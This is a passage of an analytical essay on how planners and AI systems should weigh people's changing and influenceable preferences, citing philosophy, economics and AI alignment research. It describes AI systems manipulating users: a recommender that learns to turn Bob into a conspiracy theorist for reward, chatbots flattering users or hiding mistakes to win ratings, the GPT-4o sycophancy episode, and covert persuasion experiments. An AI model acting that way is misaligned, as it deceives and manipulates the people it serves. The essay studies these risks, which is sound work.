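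Allcott and a larger team repeated the experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 election. Staying off the platform for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. It is therefore fairly clear that leaving makes people slightly happier on average. But a planner can't conclude that people should leave unless happiness is the right benchmark.

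### A fairer test

An ideal test would compare how a person's life went with how it would have gone if the planner had followed the other guide. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define two tests of this kind for systems that recommend outings. One checks whether the outing is likely to be worth the journey. The other measures regret, or how much better the person could have done elsewhere.

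Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 10 to a woman and costs her 7 in time and petrol, while a nearby café is worth 6 and costs her 1. The restaurant passes the first test, with a net benefit of 3. But the café would have given her a net benefit of 5, so her regret is 2. A system that allowed at most 1 unit of regret would not recommend the restaurant.

Nobody can observe both evenings, so Uğurel and Yabe use simulated travellers. This avoids the problem of the benchmark because the researchers specify in advance what makes each traveller better off, but the positions disagree about what makes real people better off.

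The city could run a better test with its food boxes. The test needs households whose choices conflict with their statements, because in the others, choices and statements both favour the same box. At least 300 households asked for vegetables and then took ready meals. Suppose 300 of these volunteer for a trial. Half get vegetables for three months and then ready meals for three months, and the other half get them in the reverse order. The city measures their health, cooking time and life satisfaction in both periods. At the end, it asks each household which box it now thinks is better for its members. To discourage answers given only out of politeness, the city treats each answer as an order for the next three months.

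This final answer, or later endorsement, is a fairer benchmark than the original choice or statement because households give it after trying both boxes. If most households endorse vegetables and also do better on them by the other measures, their statements were the better guide, and nearly everyone who treats preferences as evidence should accept that. If they endorse ready meals and do better on those, their choices were the better guide.

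The results could also conflict if most households endorsed ready meals even though their blood pressure was lower on vegetables. The positions would still support different deliveries, but the city would know that the households had tried both boxes and cared more about something other than their blood pressure, so it could no longer attribute their choice to inexperience.

Later endorsement can mislead too. A household that expects little may endorse whatever it gets, as Sen's widows might have done. The trial itself could also change what people want. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed made users' political opinions more conservative, so those users' later verdict on the feed would partly reflect its influence. The city could check for this by comparing the two halves of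 its trial. If each half endorsed whichever box it had received last, their endorsements would mostly reflect what they had got used to.

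## Which preferences count when a person's preferences change

Suppose a household sincerely wanted ready meals in January and sincerely wants vegetables in July, and the city did not cause the change. If the city only has to fill July's box, it can send vegetables. But many decisions have lasting effects. A person who chooses a career at 20 or a pension at 30 is choosing for their 70-year-old self, who may want quite different things.

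### How preferences change

People's values can change gradually or abruptly, and the change can be lasting or brief, as Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. A planner also needs to know what caused the change.

Learning is the easiest case because it brings a person closer to her informed preference. A woman who learns that a riverside flat floods may stop wanting it, but she still wants a dry home, so her earlier self would agree with the change.

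Habit can make a man want coffee every morning without teaching him anything about coffee. Ageing can change what people enjoy. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension now and get a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today but probably won't at ninety. People also adapt to what they can get, as Sen's widows may have done.

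The philosopher L. A. Paul described a more drastic kind of change in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and having the child may change what she cares about. So she can't simply judge how well each option fits her values. Paul suggests that she could instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life is like. Pettigrew thinks she can treat her future values as uncertain and estimate them from other people's experience. Paul objects that such a decision might not be authentically her own. That objection matters less to a planner setting parental leave for thousands of families, because it has to rely on averages anyway.

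### Past, present or future

In a 1953 paper, Harsanyi considered how to judge welfare when tastes vary. If a person's old and new tastes favour the same option, the planner need not choose between them. If they conflict, the planner has to compare how well off the person would be with each set of tastes, which is much like comparing the welfare of two people.

The simplest rule is to follow people's present preferences. The planner can ask people what they want now, and they can complain if the planner ignores them. But this rule would let Erik buy a trip for his old age that he will hate when the time comes.

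A planner could instead use the preferences a person will have when the results arrive. That would spare Erik the rides, but it gives no answer when the decision itself shapes those preferences. Pettigrew describes someone choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. Whichever she reads, she will get so caught up in it that she will be glad she picked it. Her later preferences therefore don't help her choose. If she prefers the romance now, that seems a good enough reason to read it.

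Past preferences have fewer defenders. When the philosopher Derek Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet. He wrote that this desire "was not conditional on its own persistence", meaning that he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to be one. Parfit asked whether the desire still gave him a reason to write poems after he had lost it. Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to decide based on what he wanted ten years ago.

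Pettigrew disagrees, using the example of Blandine, who for years gave up time with her friends to practise music and study so that she could support herself as a musician. She has just lost interest in music and now wants to study physics. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her earlier goal of a career in music, because the sacrifices she made for it helped her get her university place. Governments already follow some past preferences, such as when courts enforce the wills of people who have died.

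### Weighing the selves

Under Pettigrew's own rule, a person evaluates an option by taking a weighted average of the values their past, present and future selves give it, with weights that sum to 1.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for self-direction, but research suggests that police training leads recruits to value conformity more. In his figures, her past and present selves value the police job at 2 and her future self would value it at 18, while all three value the conservation job at 6. The table adds a third option, a place in a band, which she used to want.

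| | Police | Conservation | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past self | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Present self | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Future self, after taking that option | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Equal weights | 7.3 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Weights of 20%, 60% and 20% | 5.2 | 6 | 4.4 |

Aneri should join the band if only her past self counts, take the conservation job if only her present self counts, and join the police if only her future self counts. Without the band, the choice depends entirely on the weight w that she gives her future self. The police job wins when

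2(1 − w) + 18w > 6

which holds when w is above a quarter.

Pettigrew shows that equal weights can give an ugly result, though they may seem the fairest choice. Suppose one option is to make an oppressive society a little better, with values again of 6 throughout, and the other is to learn to like the oppression, with values of 2, 2 and 18. Equal weights favour learning to like it, because its values total 22 and the other option's total 18.

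Pettigrew therefore gives a self more or less weight depending on how closely it is connected to the present self. A self may count for more if the present self has benefited from its sacrifices, shares its memories and beliefs, or has similar values. In another of his examples, Fernando can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects to want the money to go to his children once he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, because his values in retirement will be very different from his current ones.

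This advice suits Fernando at 30 better than it suits a planner. At 70, he could use the same reasoning to discount the preferences he had when he gave his money away as a young man. A pension fund serves him at both ages and has no obvious reason to adopt the weights he favors at the age when he is choosing. It also can't give earlier and later preferences equal weight without first deciding how to treat people who have learned to like oppression, and it can't decide that from their preferences.

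Parfit's best-known case concerns authority more than welfare. A young Russian socialist is due to inherit large estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it. He expects to lose his ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he asks, and Parfit thinks she should refuse, because she made her promise to the young man and the older man can't release her from it.

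If that is right, an earlier decision can bind a person's later self if the person foresaw how they would change, as the gambler did when he barred himself from betting sites. But few people foresee this well. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found that people of all ages think they have changed a good deal but expect to change much less in future. A signature on a forty-year commitment is therefore weak evidence that the person considered how they might change over that time.

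### Paths that never lead back

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) looks for a way to rank states without choosing between a person's selves. He compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod can still be useful to someone who knows how its length changes.

A person's preferences are adapted to a state if they are the ones she settles into when that state lasts long enough. Her preferences are adaptive, in this sense, if whenever she prefers an option to her present state, she still prefers it after she has moved to it and got used to it. A Berliner who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there. The definition also allows someone to prefer Berlin while she lives in Berlin and Paris while she lives in Paris, in which case her answer to which city is better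 would show only where she lives.

Von Weizsäcker's solution is to ask whether she could get from one state to the other by steps she would accept. Such a series of steps, called an improvement path, starts from a state she is adapted to. At each step she moves to a state she prefers, by the tastes she has at that point, and then adapts to it.

Suppose the city adds a mixed box, half vegetables and half ready meals. The table shows what each box is worth to a household, depending on which box the household is used to.

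| Used to | Ready meals | Mixed box | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready meals | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Mixed box | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Vegetables | 2 | 6 | 9 |

A household used to ready meals would refuse vegetables, which are worth only 3 to it, but would accept the mixed box, which is worth 6. Once it is used to the mixed box, it values that box at 7 and vegetables at 8, so it would then accept vegetables too. After it gets used to vegetables, it values them at 9.

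The path can't lead back to ready meals, and the reason is simple if satisfaction is comparable across tastes. Write U(y; x) for the value of y to someone used to x. In the table, each box is worth most to a household that is used to it, which is the assumption von Weizsäcker makes in his short proof. Each step then raises the number, and adapting never lowers it:

U(x; x) < U(y; x) ≤ U(y; y) < U(z; y) ≤ U(z; z)

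Here that is 5 < 6 < 7 < 8 < 9. The numbers rise at every step, so a path that starts with ready meals at 5 cannot return to them.

Many economists reject such comparisons, so he also gives a longer proof that avoids them. It assumes that the amounts of goods can vary continuously, that people prefer more of everything, and that different sets of tastes fit together in a regular way. The result fails without some assumptions of this kind. Suppose a woman who is used to A ranks the options B, A, C, from best to worst. When she is used to B, she ranks them C, B, A, and when she is used to C, she ranks them A, C, B. Her preferences are adaptive by his definition, because after each move she would choose, she still prefers the new option to the old one. Yet she can go from A to B to C and back to A. A planner that offers only three boxes would therefore need to check for cycles.

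Anti-adaptive preferences produce circles even more easily. A household that tires of whatever it has might prefer ready meals when it is used to vegetables, and vegetables when it is used to ready meals. Each swap is an improvement by its tastes at the time, but after two swaps it is back where it started. Von Weizsäcker doesn't count an ordinary liking for variety as this kind of problem. If a family alternates between meat and fish, the planner can treat a week of both as a single option.

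### One ranking for all the selves

If improvement paths never return to their start, the planner can sometimes rank every state on a single scale. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, takes the absence of circular paths as an assumption and proves that there is then a function V with this property:

V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement path leads from x to y

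He calls V a quasi-utility function, because it looks like an ordinary utility function but doesn't describe anyone's tastes at any particular time. In the example, V ranks vegetables first, the mixed box second and ready meals last, whichever box the household is used to.

The planner can in principle infer V from what people buy. It would keep prices and incomes fixed until purchases settled, then treat those long-run purchases as if someone with fixed tastes had made them. People's first reactions to a price change would mislead it, because they adjust further as their tastes change. If vegetables become cheaper, a household may buy slightly more this month and a lot more next year.

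The theorem depends on a demanding condition, that purchases settle at the same point whatever tastes people start with. Someone who drank as a teenager and someone who never touched alcohol may face the same prices all their lives and still end up buying very different things. Von Weizsäcker accepts that when the end point depends on the starting point, a person may get stuck at an option that is only the best of those nearby.

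### Potatoes and cigarettes

Christoph Vanberg asks what a planner would do with V. The household in the example would accept the mixed box and then vegetables, so V ranks vegetables above ready meals. But the household would refuse to switch directly from ready meals to vegetables. If V shows what is truly better for the household, the planner could conclude that the refusal is a mistake and impose the switch, as parents do when they make a child practise the piano.

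In one of von Weizsäcker's own examples, the kings of Prussia went to great trouble to persuade or force their subjects to eat potatoes, and once the subjects were used to potatoes, the subjects chose to eat them freely. A planner that consulted only V might approve of the kings' methods.

Von Weizsäcker probably wouldn't want a planner to anticipate new tastes, since he says that in a free society a choice is legitimate simply because it is the person's own. He prefers to leave that to entrepreneurs, who may launch a product that most people think they don't want but then buy. Vanberg replies that if choices are legitimate in themselves, the planner doesn't need a single ranking.

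Vanberg also questions von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom, which holds that people would rather follow an improvement path than stay where they are, even though they know their tastes will change on the way. That is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for tobacco and alcohol. Suppose a nonsmoker would like one cigarette a day, five once he is used to one, and twenty once he is used to five. He would accept every step, so V ranks twenty a day above none. If he could see the whole path at the start, he might well refuse the first cigarette.

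A planner can't distinguish the pianist from the smoker by the steps alone, since both end up wanting more of what they have. It would need other evidence, such as their health or whether they wish they had never started. V could still help the city decide which boxes to offer next, but it gives the city no reason to send a box that the household has refused.

### A change of mind or a slip

All these rules assume that the planner can tell when a preference has changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how hard this is in *Moral Change or Noise?* They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink, and how many years of life they would gain.

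The researchers analysed data from the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 questions, and the sessions were spread over up to two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, so a person who completed all five sessions answered each of them ten times.

On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers to a question differed from their usual answer, depending on the question. The top figure is larger than it looks, because even someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their usual answer, which is by definition the more common one, only about 34% to 38% of the time. People were less consistent on questions they found harder.

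This inconsistency made people harder to predict. The researchers measured how consistently each person answered the repeated questions, and how well a simple model of their answers in one session matched a model of the next. They then split the participants at the median on each measure. When an AI model learned from one person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Among the less stable people, errors also increased with the time since training in three of four tests. The study covered only two weeks, so a planner that asks people once and relies on the answers for years would probably do worse.

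Repeating questions within a session helps somewhat to tell a change of mind from noise. If a woman chooses patient A and then, twenty minutes later, patient B, she probably slipped or finds the two almost equal. But if she chooses A six times over three sessions and then B four times over the next two, she has very likely changed her mind. If she still favoured A and had an independent one-in-ten chance of slipping on each answer, the chance of four Bs in a row would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

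But people whose preferences change steadily may not have thought the change through. Many of the most consistent participants relied on fewer facts about the kidney patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this, and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. A planner could ask again when people are rested, and show them their earlier answers to see which they stand by.

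Pettigrew discusses two cases that even this might not resolve. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear has overpowered them. Brenda converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, when she thinks she has years to live. She is in a car crash on the way home and asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values really have changed. A hospital should send for the priest in both cases, because it is in no position to tell a frightened man like Bill what he believes.

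### Decisions that selves can share

When a person's preferences change, a planner can often avoid choosing between the earlier and later ones by keeping its decisions reversible. If Fernando's pension fund lets him give a tenth of his pension to charity and cancel at any time, he can decide about each payment according to what he wants when it is made. This favours his later preferences, since he can undo his earlier decision, whereas an irrevocable gift would favour the preferences he had when he signed.

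A planner can also record when a person agreed to something and what she knew at the time, then ask her again after a fixed period. For irreversible decisions, it could require the same answer on two dates some months apart. That would screen out many choices made in a passing mood, but it wouldn't help with a change that comes thirty years later, and the delay may do harm. Commitments like the gambler's have to be harder to cancel, but an end date keeps them from binding people for life.

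Some goods can be divided between selves. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest a way to score an AI assistant that books restaurants for a group of friends. Every ten dinners, the method counts how many times each friend has had the food he or she likes so far. At the end it multiplies all the counts together, as if each friend at each date were a separate person. Suppose one friend likes Thai food, another likes Italian, and they have twenty dinners. If the first ten are all Thai and the next ten all Italian, the counts are 10 and 0 after ten dinners and 10 and 10 after twenty, so the score is 0. If the dinners alternate, the counts are 5 and 5, then 10 and 10, and the score is 2,500. Because the counts are multiplied, neglecting anyone at any date lowers the score sharply. The method works for dinners, which can alternate, but it doesn't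 suit Aneri's choice, because she can't spend alternate days as a police officer and a conservation officer.

Food boxes are easy to divide and change. The city could ask every household to renew its order each quarter and let it switch in any week. A household used to ready meals could try the mixed box for a month and go back to ready meals if it didn't like the box. The city should be slower to sign a ten-year contract with a vegetable supplier, even if every household wants vegetables this July.

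## What follows when the planner itself changes what people want

Letting households renew their orders each quarter protects them less if the city can influence what they order. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 households want vegetables and 400 want ready meals, but the supplier has only 400 vegetable boxes. The city can give 800 households what they want, and the other 200 have to take ready meals. If the mayor judges the food department by how many households get the box they want, the department can raise its score to 1,000 by finding 200 more vegetable boxes or, probably for less money, by sending out leaflets that convince 200 households that vegetables aren't worth the trouble of cooking.

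Nobody in the department has to intend this. If officials try several leaflets and keep whichever one is followed by the biggest rise in the score, they may well end up with the one that puts people off vegetables. An AI system that learns by trial and error could find that leaflet much faster.

### Laws and prices that shape tastes

Planners were changing people's tastes long before AI. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) collect examples relevant to climate policy in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, where "endogenous" means that the policy itself affects the preferences. People who move from a city with good public transport to one that depends on cars tend to own fewer cars, apparently because they learned to live without them. Schools can influence which foods children grow up liking. Status symbols change too. Leisure was a mark of wealth in the 1890s, but many people now work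 longer hours to pay for things that impress others.

Prices can also change what people care about. In a study of Israeli day-care centres published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that a small fine for collecting children late led more parents to come late. Parents kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine, perhaps because they had come to see late pickup as a service.

A planner that judges policies by how well they satisfy preferences faces a problem when its policies change those preferences. Mattauch and Hepburn imagine an official designing a new urban district who can base its transport either on electric cars or on walking, cycling and trams. Both would be low-carbon. If residents come to like whatever the official builds, they could favour either design in a survey ten years later, depending on which was built.

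The costs of a policy can change in the same way. Suppose a driver would want £2,000 a year to give up her car today, but only £500 after ten years in a district with good trams. An economist who assumes her tastes are fixed will still put the cost at £2,000 a year then, four times too high. Mattauch and Hepburn conclude that models with fixed tastes overestimate the cost of cutting emissions when policy makes people want low-carbon goods more.

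The official can't stay neutral, because the district needs some kind of transport. If she builds nothing, the existing roads will go on shaping what people want. The economist Samuel Bowles, whose 1998 survey Mattauch and Hepburn draw on, wrote that people's preferences affect others, so how people acquire them is "a matter of public concern". But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make every kind acceptable. A city that has to choose a street plan can still avoid running a misleading advertising campaign.

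### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Standard models of how AI systems make decisions use a single, fixed reward function, which gives each action a number for how good it is. The system tries to get the highest total. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change, and let the system's actions change it. At each step the person is in some state of mind, written θ (theta), and

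R_θ(a)

is the value she gives to action a when she is in that state. Each action can affect both the world and her next state of mind. A person in one state can also judge what happens to her in another, as when someone sober objects in advance to what she will ask for when drunk.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. At first, Bob values the system doing nothing at 10 and showing him the content at −100. Once he has seen it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values seeing more at 100. Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step.

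| Number of steps | Total if it does nothing | Total if it always shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system leaves Bob alone if it plans only two steps ahead but turns him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans three or more, because the first step loses 110 points compared with doing nothing and every later step gains 90. By Bob's original preferences, ten steps of conspiracy content are worth −1,000 points.

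Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 1, about a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back once the system has changed her. Suppose changing her would make her long-run average satisfaction, judged by her new preferences, higher than the best the system could achieve without changing her, judged by her old ones. Then a system that scores each moment by her preferences at that moment, and plans far enough ahead, will always change her, because the repeated gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss from making the change.

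Someone could accept this and say Bob is better off, since he ends up so satisfied. That assumes the numbers from his two states of mind are on the same scale and can be added together, an assumption von Weizsäcker's short proof also makes. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two Bobs could also exaggerate. If the original Bob saw the totals, he could strengthen his objection from −100 to −10,000, and the converted Bob could respond by raising his own figure.

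### Eight ways of keeping score

Scoring each moment by current preferences is one of eight methods that Carroll and colleagues compare. The table shows what a system using each method would do with Bob and Derek. Bob starts out wanting no conspiracy content. Derek, who is based on Parfit's would-be poet, longs to write poetry but would hate it once he started, and he won't start unless the system pushes him.

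| Preferences that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Current ones, at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final ones | Converts him | Pushes him |
| Initial ones | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Current ones, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Current ones, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
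| One privileged set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every set he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Counting only final preferences removes any reason to avoid changing what people want, because their earlier objections no longer matter. The system would convert Bob even if it looked just one step ahead, since the converted Bob rates the content 100 and the original Bob rates doing nothing only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this method. People rate an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can win them over and score well by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

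A system that serves people's initial preferences gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by, but it can lock people in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content and draw him back whenever he starts to doubt. The system can also move people away from the preferences it is serving. Derek's initial ambition counts in favour of poetry however much he comes to dislike it, so the system keeps him writing even though he now values each step at −10.

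Carroll and colleagues also consider judging the system by the preferences a person would have developed if it had done nothing. This standard lets people change their minds, but Derek would have kept his ambition, so the system still pushes him. The standard also gives the system no credit for changing people for the better, as when a tutor helps a pupil who hated maths come to enjoy it.

A stricter version uses current preferences but forbids any action that would make them develop differently than they would without the system. This would forbid the tutor's best lessons. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it allows only inaction.

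Planning only one step ahead stops the system from converting Bob for the sake of later reward, but it encourages clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later. A system that counts only the click will choose that headline, which is one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead. Changing how far ahead a system plans can therefore prevent one kind of influence while encouraging another.

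The planner can choose a privileged set of preferences, such as those Bob would have if he were better informed, and use it throughout. Extrapolated volition works this way. How well the method works depends on which set the planner chooses, and it can still make Derek miserable if the planner privileges his ambition.

### Improvement by every view

The last method, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, allows a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. With EU_θ(π) for the total value of policy π as judged from state of mind θ, the condition is

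EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve by any view without making it worse by another. Whichever preferences people end up with, they can't complain that such a system left them worse off than if it had never existed.

Bob's original preferences rule out every use of conspiracy content, since each step of it scores 110 points lower than doing nothing. Only inaction remains. A single set of preferences is enough to rule out a policy, even a set that the person would acquire only through manipulation. For example, the preferences Bob would have as a conspiracy theorist might rule out teaching him to check sources, even if he has never seen a conspiracy video.

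The condition is less restrictive when the person's possible selves disagree less. The household in the previous section valued the mixed box above ready meals, whichever of the three boxes it was used to. So if inaction means continuing to send ready meals, the condition allows the city to switch to the mixed box. It does not allow the city to switch entirely to vegetables, because the household would object while it was still used to ready meals.

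That conclusion relies on knowing what counts as inaction. This may be obvious for a household that already receives ready meals, but the official designing a new district has no option of doing nothing. It is also unclear what a social media feed would show if its ranking system did nothing.

Carroll and colleagues use another example to show that no formula of this kind can be right everywhere. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can urge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has energy she is glad it did and wants it to urge her again next time. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would accept the trainer nudging Diana, though some would call that paternalistic, while few would approve of converting Bob. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so a planner needs other information, such as how the change comes about.

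### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

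One change added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

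The episode is good evidence that training a system on people's approval can make it behave in ways its developers think are bad for those people. It's much weaker evidence that the system changed what anyone wanted. Most people already enjoy praise, and the chatbot may just have given them more of it. OpenAI published no measurements of users' preferences before and after the update, which lasted only a few days.

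### Experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how flattery affects people's judgement in three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. They also found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues details two of them. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for some people but not others. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

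| | Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A planner that learned from their ratings would therefore give them more sycophantic answers, even though those answers made them less willing to apologise.

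The researchers asked these questions straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether anyone still felt the same a week later. The gap might come partly from the other chatbot, which may have made some people less sure of themselves than they were at the start. Willingness to apologise also depends on beliefs about who was at fault, so someone who came to believe that her sister started the argument may be less willing to apologise but care about her sister as much as ever.

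### How long persuasion lasts

Other experiments followed people for longer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. When participants rated their attitudes again, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a separate study of charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

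About a seventh of the AI's effect therefore lasted. That isn't much for one person, but it came from a single conversation, and many people talk to a chatbot every day. Repeated persuasion could add up, or people could learn to discount it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested repeated persuasion and found the small effect stated in its title. A pilot for that experiment found a clearer effect. In July 2026 the researchers gave 4,423 people a chatbot with hidden instructions that applied only when social media came up. For some participants, the chatbot was instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest, to give a balanced account. While the instructions were active, the first group's attitudes to social media were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's. Nine weeks after the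 researchers removed the instructions, the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance.

Several weeks after the instructions were gone, people in the persuaded group were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, an effect that lasted longer than most others in the pilot. This is a belief about a fact, so a planner could correct it by telling people what scientists think. The researchers had not registered the pilot's analysis in advance, which makes its smaller findings less certain.

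*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports more durable effects, but the follow-up came after only 14 to 16 days, and just 47 people, with an average age of about 23, completed it. Most of the effect in the larger persuasion study disappeared within ten months, so two weeks is too short to establish that anyone's values changed permanently.

Together, these experiments make it seem unlikely that a few conversations permanently change what most people want. They provide less evidence about the effects of an assistant that someone uses every day for years. They also leave the central mechanism in Carroll and colleagues' model largely untested, because researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade or flatter. To test it, researchers would have to train a system on users' satisfaction over a long period, without telling it to influence anyone,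 and see whether it learned to make users easier to satisfy.

### Preferences about how to change

People can have preferences about how their preferences are changed, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Diana might be happy for a trainer to nag her into exercise, while Bob would surely not agree to let a video feed convert him. These differ from meta-preferences, which concern what a person wants to want. A woman might want to like vegetables and still object if the city used hypnosis to make her like them.

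Franklin and colleagues draw on an argument that covert influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have their preferences. On this view, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but subliminal messages and induced addiction are not. They also cite Sunstein's test, under which influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. A cooking class would pass because people can think about what they learn there, while a feed that exploits boredom would probably fail.

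Asking people how they are willing to change would let a planner treat Diana and Bob differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't directly represent this willingness, because its reward functions rate actions rather than the change from one state of mind to another.

Mattauch and Hepburn see limits to relying on people's higher-level preferences when policies last for decades. Many people have no view about which city would form their tastes best, and some don't realise that a city forms tastes at all. People who haven't been born can't say how they would like a transport system to shape them. A planner could also change these higher-level preferences. If a chatbot gradually persuades a user that resisting its advice is childish, her later consent to its influence is worth very little.

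Mattauch and Hepburn think it may be more practical to aim at well-being directly. A change in tastes is then one more effect of a policy, and the standard for judging the policy stays the same. But a planner that judges policies by reported happiness can still improve its results by making people easier to please. The city could make the old man on the fourth floor happier by convincing him that going out is overrated, instead of installing a lift. Measuring what he can do would prevent that. Mattauch and Hepburn also warn that nobody can forecast well what will make people happy several decades from now.

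### Endorsement and limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) would let an AI system try to improve a person's life only within several limits, one of which is reflective endorsement. At the end of a period, the person looks back on what happened from the state of mind she has by then, and her dissatisfaction must be below a set level.

This test alone would permit Bob's conversion, because the converted Bob is delighted with it. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far the system may move a person's preferences from what they would have been under some baseline. They set one limit on the gap at any time and another on the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

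Suppose a household's liking for vegetables would have stayed at 40 out of 100, but a city campaign raises it to 44, 48, 50 and 50 in successive quarters. The gaps from 40 are 4, 8, 10 and 10, which add up to 32. If the limits are 12 for each gap and 30 for the total, the campaign exceeds the limit on the total.

This way of counting adds another 10 to the total every quarter that the household's liking stays at 50, even though the city has stopped campaigning. Awkwardly, a cooking course that benefits people for years would therefore use up more of the allowance than an advert they forget in a month. The limits also depend on the baseline. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest the baseline might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They accept that how people would be if left alone is a poor baseline when those people are already caught in addiction or discrimination.

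Another of their limits would do more to protect Bob. It bars the system from acting in ways that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If converting Bob means making him believe things that are false, the conversion breaks this rule even if he is pleased afterwards. The rule wouldn't stop a feed that gave him a craving for short videos without showing him anything untrue. Kanwal and Tran would also have the system keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants, which would make it easier for her to change course.

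The proposal is more a list of things to measure than a finished method. Kanwal and Tran don't say how to set the limits or how to observe a person's state of mind, which they describe as open research questions that involve ethical judgements. Still, requiring several kinds of evidence is better than relying on one, because a manipulator who can win someone's later approval may find it harder to do so gradually and without spreading false beliefs or closing off alternatives.

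### Evidence of welcome influence

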